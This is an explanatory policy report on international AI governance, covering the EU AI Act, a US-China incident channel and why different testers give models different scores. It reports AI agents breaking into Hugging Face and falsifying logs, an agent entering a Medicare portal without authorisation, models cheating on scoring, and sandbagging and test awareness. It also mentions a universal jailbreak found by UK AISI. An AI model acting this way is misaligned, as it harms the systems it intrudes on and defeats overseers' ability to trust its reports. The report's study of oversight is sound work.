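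The United States has been building its own group. In November 2026 it signed a declaration in San Francisco with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, to protect sensitive AI technology and supply chains. One of the planned working groups covers AI safety and resilience, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles". Some countries want to belong to both camps. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica, an earlier US-led alliance on AI supply chains, in June and WAICO in July. Washington has since drafted a warning that countries that join the competing Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. If it enforces this, countries that might have carried proposals between the two sides will have to choose one.

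### The EU AI Act and its reach abroad

The EU's AI Act is a regional law rather than an international agreement, but it applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including American companies that train their models outside Europe.

Developers of models with systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, have the heaviest duties. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that they will. Companies plan such training runs far ahead, so the notice may come before training ends. Developers must also test their models, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties.

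The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now proceed in steps:

- It can require a developer to supply documents and other information about a model.
- If the information is not enough, or if independent experts have warned of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that may include the source code.
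- It can require the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the largest fine would be €1.2 billion. That is a serious penalty for hiding an incident or skipping a test, but it is small compared with what a company expects to gain if it believes the winner will take everything. Losing the European market could cost such a company much more than the fine.

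A developer might also choose to leave that market. In 2024, for example, Meta blamed unpredictable regulation for its decision not to offer the EU a model that could process images. The Act generally does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, or AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that kept its strongest model in-house, used it to develop the next one and offered neither in Europe could probably avoid most of these duties. The Commission supervises companies and has no authority to inspect what the US or Chinese government is doing.

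### Who would check that states comply?

| Body or agreement | Members | Legal force | Main output | US part in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Invited governments; 86 countries endorsed the 2026 declaration at first count | None | Declarations and voluntary company commitments | Signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, not in Paris |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Over 100 experts; advisers from over 30 countries and organisations | None | Review of the evidence, in 2025 and 2026 | Backed the first edition, not the second |
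| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | None | Annual report | Voted against the appointments; two Americans are members |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | None | Yearly discussion | Entitled to attend as a UN member |
| OECD principles and G7 reporting framework | OECD, G7 and other adherents; companies volunteer | None | Principles, code of conduct and company reports | Yes, and US companies have filed reports |
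| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding on parties once in force | Treaty text | Signed, not ratified |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Treaty; entry into force unconfirmed | Founding agreement; promised training and joint projects | No |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU states | Binding on developers in the EU market | Duties, evaluations and fines | No, but US companies must comply |

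Governments could try to use these bodies for the rule imagined earlier, which made training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP conditional on safety tests. They could negotiate it at a summit or in the Dialogue, and the two scientific reports would help them debate the danger. The OECD could probably draft a form for declaring training runs, and the Network's testing institutes could work on the tests.

The existing bodies could do little to verify or enforce an agreement on frontier AI. No government has to declare its country's large training runs or stock of AI chips to any of them. None of them employs inspectors who could visit a data centre in another country and compare a declaration with the machines inside. If the United States or China accused the other of an undeclared training run, no body would have the authority to examine the evidence and decide whether a breach had occurred, and no agreed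 penalty would follow.

The EU performs some of these functions for companies in its own market, so they are possible in principle. But no body in the table with such powers includes both the United States and China. The two countries meet at the summits and at the UN, where nobody can compel them to do anything. Giving such powers to one of the other bodies would still leave a large gap, because the UN panel and Dialogue, the convention, WAICO and the EU's Act do not cover military AI. A government could therefore put its most advanced project under its defence ministry without breaking any rules.

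For now, a state's chance of catching another cheating depends mostly on its own intelligence services, leaks and what companies choose to publish. A government with good intelligence might become fairly confident that a rival was complying, but would find it much harder to convince a third country without revealing its sources. Countries with weaker intelligence services would have to rely on its assessment.

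## What has the United States accepted and refused so far?

The United States helped set up several of these bodies, but it has never accepted one that could inspect its AI developers or limit what they train. Since 2025 it has opposed global governance of AI altogether. But it has begun to discuss AI risks directly with China, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents.

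### Voluntary cooperation under Biden

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The hypothetical rule described earlier uses the same threshold, but Biden's order did not prohibit any training. At the Bletchley summit a few days later, his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American AI safety institute to develop tests.

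The United States then led the effort to connect the new institutes in different countries. In November 2024 it hosted their network's first meeting in San Francisco and became the network's first chair. The ten members, nine countries and the EU, agreed to work towards shared testing methods. The network had no authority over companies, and any member could ignore its findings.

The Biden administration also drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. That July the administration supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries to use AI, and in September it signed the Council of Europe convention. These steps obliged the United States to do little, so the next administration could change course without breaking many international commitments on AI.

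### From Paris to New Delhi

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and he objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. The United States did not sign the summit's statement. But Vance called for international rules that would foster the technology rather than strangle it, so he had not ruled out every kind of agreement.

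In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models, but the department also asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, set out the policy in more detail. It objected that too many efforts at the UN, the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. (The United States had agreed to the G7's code of conduct less than two years before.) The plan called for American officials to use their position in those bodies to promote innovation and counter Chinese influence, and did not propose leaving them. It also called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security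 risks, which kept the part of the earlier policy that an international effort would need most.

The refusal became more general in September 2025. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". One day earlier, Trump had promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of an "AI verification system". He meant using AI to check compliance with the ban, which is very different from letting inspectors check AI systems. Still, the administration can't easily object to international verification in principle after proposing it for biological weapons.

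At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI, but the United States still endorsed the summit's declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. That same month, the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel, which can only write reports. The United States seems to care at least as much about who runs an arrangement as about what the arrangement requires.

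### Which bodies has the United States left?

In January 2026, Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations. A few of them, such as the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the Freedom Online Coalition, deal with technology policy. The OECD and the ITU were not on the list.

The US withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is probably the departure that matters most for AI. It takes effect at the end of December 2026. UNESCO's members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the agency helps to run the UN's Global Dialogue. The State Department gave reasons unrelated to AI, including UNESCO's social and cultural programmes and its admission of Palestine. The United States can still attend the Dialogue, which is open to every UN member.

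The United States also stayed in the institutes' network under Trump, though by the end of 2025 the members had dropped "safety" from the network's name. It has thus remained in most of the forums where governments discuss frontier AI, but has refused to let those discussions lead to rules.

### Geneva and Lima

The talks with China began under Biden. He and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

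In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents agreed on one sentence, which affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published it in its summary of the meeting, and the Chinese government's summary echoed it. Neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system, so nobody can verify the declaration. But both governments have put it in writing, so either would find it awkward to deny later.

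Trump and Xi also discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

### The September agreement in two versions

On 20 September 2026, in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that he kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. Xi's state visit to Washington ended five days later, and both governments then published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions:

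| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
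| **Incidents** | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |

The versions are so similar that officials must have negotiated the wording together. The most visible difference is what they call AI. Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, regardless of how capable a system is. The White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and the state news agency Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

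Two days later, China's Commerce Ministry said that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks, which Bessent leads with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, and that they had already held its first session during the September negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue senior leaders who meet often, but it also ties AI safety to disputes over tariffs. China has broken off technical talks over unrelated disputes before. In July 2024, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

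Neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would then tell the other. The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance of AI and wanted the UN to have a central role. At the UN, the United States had rejected that kind of governance.

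This may still be close to the most the two countries can manage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thought the dialogue could at least help each government understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

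### What Bessent promised, and what happened in Shenzhen

Bessent described a more ambitious agenda in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing the most capable models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. In September he had also mentioned future protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from non-state actors. Neither government's September text had gone that far. Of everything the administration has offered China, the exchange on testing comes closest to what the employees asked for in July, because it concerns one of the tools itself.

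Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In its summary of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination to manage AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The incident channel seemed no closer. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described it as something the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore", which is weaker than the September promise to establish it. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, and Beijing was threatening countermeasures.

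The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The main international bodies leave out military AI, so a real commitment on it would be new.

There is little evidence that the United States and China reached an understanding on human control of military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted a Xinhua report that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", but those words could also apply to civilian AI. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat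 algoritmus* compared Bessent's account of the understanding with the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and found that the understanding covered many more operations. But both governments put the Lima statement in writing, while the public knows of the newer understanding only from an interview with Bessent.

It is also unclear what counts as human involvement. It could mean that a commander approves an entire operation in advance, or that a commander must confirm each strike. Even the stricter rule could fail in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under the pressure of war could come to depend on the machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. He also said that China's armed forces want AI because it speeds up decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance,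 according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Did the November exchange take place?

The Korea Times took the White House's phrase about an exchange in November to mean the meeting between the two presidents, which took place and touched on AI. If the phrase instead meant a working session led by Bessent and He, neither government seems to have announced one by early December. Officials may have met privately, but China's Commerce Ministry did announce that a new US-China trade board, part of the same set of talks, had met by video on 13 November. Its silence about the AI dialogue is therefore some evidence that no formal session took place.

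### Trump for and against guardrails

Trump's remarks that autumn are hard to reconcile. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that, before the September summit, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. After the summit, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A few days later, he signed a voluntary accord with six American technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

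At the APEC summit in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, but added that "we have to be careful". Then, on 20 November, he told reporters at the White House that AI might be "too super", and that he and Xi were going to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

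His statements are easier to reconcile if he objects to rules that an international body would write or enforce, but is open to a bargain that he strikes with Xi himself. The emphasis on "the two of us" fits this reading, as does the American record at the UN. It's unlikely that he changed his mind, because the APEC speech and the press briefing were at most a few days apart. KJZZ did point out, though, that he was under pressure from a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. "Joint guardrails" may also have been just another name for the incident channel and the military understanding.

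If the first reading is right, supporters of an international effort would do better to propose a US-China agreement, which other countries could join later, than a new organisation with a seat for everyone. But an agreement that depends on two leaders could end when either loses interest. After Shenzhen, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to step into every dispute.

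### What to expect in Miami

Trump is due to host the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, at his golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Secretary of State Marco Rubio expects 34 countries to attend, including observers, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). The United States has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks. AI is one of the summit's three main subjects, alongside deregulation and energy, but it falls under the heading of innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The G20 is unlikely to produce a text that calls for limits on AI.

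The fourth meeting of the year between Trump and Xi will probably be the more important event for AI. As early as July, sources told the South China Morning Post that the G20 summit in Miami would be a perfect backdrop for it (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). A written definition of an incident, or a named office to answer the calls, would show more progress than another statement about human control.

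### What an incident channel needs

Private companies run most frontier AI systems, so a government may have nothing to report over the planned channel because nobody has told it anything. People often compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but those two governments controlled their own missiles.

For this reason, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. Such rules have to set a deadline for reporting an incident after its discovery. They should also cover models that companies use only internally, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had some of their worst incidents of 2026 with such models.

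The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Experts who spoke to VOA had different ideas about it:

- Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
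- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks. She said that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders.

A low threshold for alerts gives early warning, but it could produce so many that officials stop paying attention, and each one would embarrass the sender. With a high threshold, the first alert may come after people have been hurt. Governments faced a similar choice after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when the Soviet Union said nothing until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. Under the convention they adopted that September, a state must notify others of an accident if the release crosses or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The duty depends on the possible effect abroad, so it can begin before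 anyone has proved harm, and an AI agreement could use a similar test.

A channel also works only if both sides answer it. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the American defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart. An AI channel would need named staff on both sides, available at all hours, who understand technical reports and can quickly get answers from companies. Triolo suggested that these staff could work in existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Bessent's Treasury and He's office lead the dialogue, but neither tests AI models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

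The last requirement is protection for secrets, which Triolo thought would decide how long the channel lasted. Suppose an American model escapes through an unknown flaw in widely used software. China would learn from a full report that American models can find such flaws and where this one is, and could use the flaw before anyone repaired it. The governments could instead report in two stages. The first message would give only the time, the systems affected, whether the incident was still going on and whether the developer had regained control. Technical details would follow once a repair was available.

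Even a good channel can't prove that an alert is true. A government that has launched a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway model, and Bessent says that attackers are already using Chinese models. The channel is therefore most useful when both governments want to avoid a crisis and need to know whether something was an accident. In the assurance game described earlier, it would help them keep a false alarm from setting off a race, but it would not reveal a secret training run.

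### Hugging Face and Medicare

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how such a channel might have worked. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA wrote, citing Reuters. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it on 10 September.

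The table applies the experts' thresholds to both cases and to a hypothetical third, in which the agent entered a Chinese government portal instead of the Australian one.

| Threshold for an alert | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Similar Chinese portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access in either country (Triolo) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
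| Effect on nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure (Sisson, for leaders) | No | Probably not | Probably not |

Only the lowest threshold covers any of them. Under that threshold, the United States would have had to tell China that an American company's agents had attacked another American company. The United States might well have refused, even though developers around the world, including Chinese ones, keep their models and code on Hugging Face.

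The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August report on the incident. The US government therefore could not have sent an accurate alert for nine days after the attack began. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American systems, with falsified logs, and would have had good reason to suspect American intelligence. In those first days, Beijing would have needed a way to ask Washington whether an American company had lost control of an AI system, and Washington would have needed a way to get a prompt answer from OpenAI. A channel that carried only alerts from the side responsible would not have met either need.

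The cause took even longer to establish. OpenAI at first thought the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but METR later investigated and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. A first alert should therefore report what happened and leave the explanation open.

In the Australian case, the government learned of the access 72 to 101 days after it happened, depending on the date in June. Faster communication between the US and Australian governments would have saved little of that time unless the US government had known earlier. A legal deadline for reporting would have helped if OpenAI discovered the access early and kept quiet, but if it discovered the access late, it first needed better monitoring of its own agents.

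The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on would not have helped Australia, because Australia isn't part of it. Australia is a close American ally and a founding member of the institutes' network, yet it still waited at least ten weeks. The United States could offer its allies the same kind of warning without negotiating with China, but it would first have to hear about such incidents from its own companies.

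## How can countries test AI systems in ways that others trust?

Bessent's plan for the United States and China to share their testing methods would be a useful start. But under the hypothetical rule described earlier, which made large training runs conditional on safety tests, each government would also have to trust the other's results. Two honest laboratories can give the same model very different scores, so a government that dislikes a result can usually find a plausible reason to doubt it.

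### From a risk to a decision

Two countries that want to know whether a new model could help criminals break into a hospital's computers first have to agree on what they are testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists three kinds of claim: that a model can do something at all, that its safeguards hold against an attacker, or that it does better than another model under the same conditions. A model may be able to plan the break-in but refuse to do it. If one country tests the public product and the other tests the model with its safeguards off, the first could correctly report that the product is safe and the second that the model is dangerous.

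The countries then need the same tasks, or at least equally hard ones. Public tasks are convenient, but their answers may have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score shows only that the model memorized them. Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing or the official answer is wrong, which lowers scores.

Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. A model that works on long tasks needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it try again after a mistake. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's hacking tests when the harness condensed the earlier parts of a long job and kept what mattered. According to OpenAI, performance also improved by up to 59% when UK AISI raised the limit in one hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model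 reads and writes), and it was still rising at the top of the range. A score from such a test is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

This step is the easiest to abuse. If a high score on a hacking test would stop a country's own developer from training its next model, the country's testers have a reason to use a poor harness and a small budget, and nobody could call the resulting score false. An agreement would therefore have to set a minimum level of testing effort, and the testers would have to publish, or at least disclose, what they did.

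The scoring method can also change the result. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task. If testers allow ten independent attempts and count any success as a pass, the model has about a 40% chance of passing (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). With 50 attempts, the chance is about 92%. One country could therefore report 5% and another 92% for the same model on the same task. The higher figure is the better guide if criminals can easily retry, and the lower one is better if a first failure would expose them.

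Finally, someone has to decide whether the score is too high. If the model solves 50 of 100 tasks, chance could move the result by about ten points in either direction, so 45% in one country and 55% in the other may not be a real difference. France's testing institute advises evaluators to work out, before running a test, which decision it will inform and which results would change that decision, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This is especially important for rival governments, because once the scores are in, each knows which threshold would suit its own companies.

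### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model that show how large these differences can be. The foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model keeps available during a long task.

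Both scores are correct. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models from different developers, because the harness behind that score doesn't favour any of them. But a customer with OpenAI's software gets something closer to the system that scored 99.9%. A treaty with a threshold of 90% would have covered Astra if it was tested with one harness but not with the other.

The second case comes from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust.

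Cheating here means getting credit through a shortcut, such as a flaw in the scoring program. OpenAI reported that METR's estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the apparent successes and threw out the cheating. Cheating changed the estimate for Sol by a factor of about 24, compared with about two for GPT-5.4. A model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low. In a hacking test, cheating may even be the most worrying result, since finding and exploiting a flaw in the scoring program takes some of the same skill.

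### What have the institutes tested together?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main attempt to make government testers' results comparable. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped the network's old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the UK became coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

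The Network ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. In the first, described in Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, members ran one model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and examined how differences in method affected the results. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Its aim, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, was a shared way of testing across many languages.

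The third and largest exercise tested agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. It had two parts, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In the part led by Singapore, two models worked through about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. Testers checked whether the models leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. The models behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the best pass rates were around 99%, but the models and topics were different.

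The institutes also tried using two other models to grade transcripts, since people can't read every transcript from a large test. These graders disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time and were more lenient in most languages. A country that relied on automatic grading could therefore rate the same model as safer than a country that used human reviewers would.

In the hacking part of the joint exercise, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU ran two openly available models on the same public tasks with the same initial settings, then changed one setting at a time. Making the answers more random hurt one model's performance but barely affected the other's. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI's later result at 100 million tokens was very different, so a testing standard that set its token limit based on the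 joint exercise would already be out of date. The testers also found that the models had run into bugs in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed.

These exercises were about how to test models. In the third, the institutes withheld the models' names and did not judge whether any of them was safe to release. The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises include every member of the Network except the United States. American staff may have helped informally, but according to those lists, the country with the most frontier developers did not take part in the work that would make its results comparable with other members' results.

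According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members and industry at the San Diego meeting agreed that evaluators should set out a clear objective, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check transcripts for errors and state how uncertain their results are. They did not settle how far to standardise reports, how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model, or which details to keep secret.

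The Network finished its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. According to UK AISI, it advises outside evaluators on how to define the objective and choose tasks, keep settings and scoring comparable, improve elicitation over several rounds, and run tests with proper logs. This covers most of the steps above, but it is only guidance. The members plan to work next on agents, which were behind both the Hugging Face and the Medicare incidents.

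### Testing before release

CAISI and UK AISI test models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign with both, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Each developer decides what to share with the testers, and the access differs from test to test.

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 is an example of what a government tester can do. Its experts tested the model's safeguards against hacking requests and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically over long conversations. OpenAI concluded that testers should attack a safeguard as hard as a real expert would. A test with simple prompts would have made the same safeguard look much stronger.

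CAISI has been working on tests that developers haven't seen. It helped Scale AI write DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they got roughly half the questions right and usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) In July, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, also started a programme that tests models on data that NIST keeps private, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

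Other countries can learn little about how the American government judges a model. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but it did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November CAISI had stopped releasing its assessments, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, which seems to be based on an Associated Press story. Officials had also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). The tests may still be good, but a foreign government would have to take the results on trust, and it would reasonably wonder whether a political office had seen them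 first.

The British institute is more open, but it can lose access to models. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until American officials had reviewed them (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Anthropic had already kept its latest Mythos model from the institute without explaining why. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would be able to test the leading models before release after all. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). If one of America's closest allies can lose access for weeks, less friendly countries have little reason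 to base a treaty on access that Washington can withdraw.

### When the model knows it is a test

Better access would not solve every problem, because models increasingly recognise tests, as the *International AI Safety Report* warned. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where the model understood that a high score might lead its developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. A model could try to avoid this by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-5.5 did not do so, and scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third.

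But Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of these samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), compared with 0% in a version of the test without the incentive. So the good result could mean that GPT-5.5 doesn't sandbag, or that it behaved well because it suspected a test. OpenAI, which published these figures, thought they were a reason for caution about the result.

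This makes a high score stronger evidence than a low one. If a model breaks into a test network without cheating, it has the skill to do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, the testers may not have tried hard enough, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. The hypothetical rule depends on low scores, because a low score would allow the next training run.

Making the tasks more realistic helps a little, but testing earlier may help more. Apollo expects some warning signs to appear partway through training but no longer be visible in the finished version, which is the one outsiders usually test. It tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that, in one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version did what the grader would reward, against its developer's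 wishes, 40% of the time, while a later version did so 87% of the time. This is one scenario in one training run, but it shows that testing only once can miss a large change.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, letting them examine unreleased models, training data and how staff respond to warnings.

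In October, Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company computers, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can insist on narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to them. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

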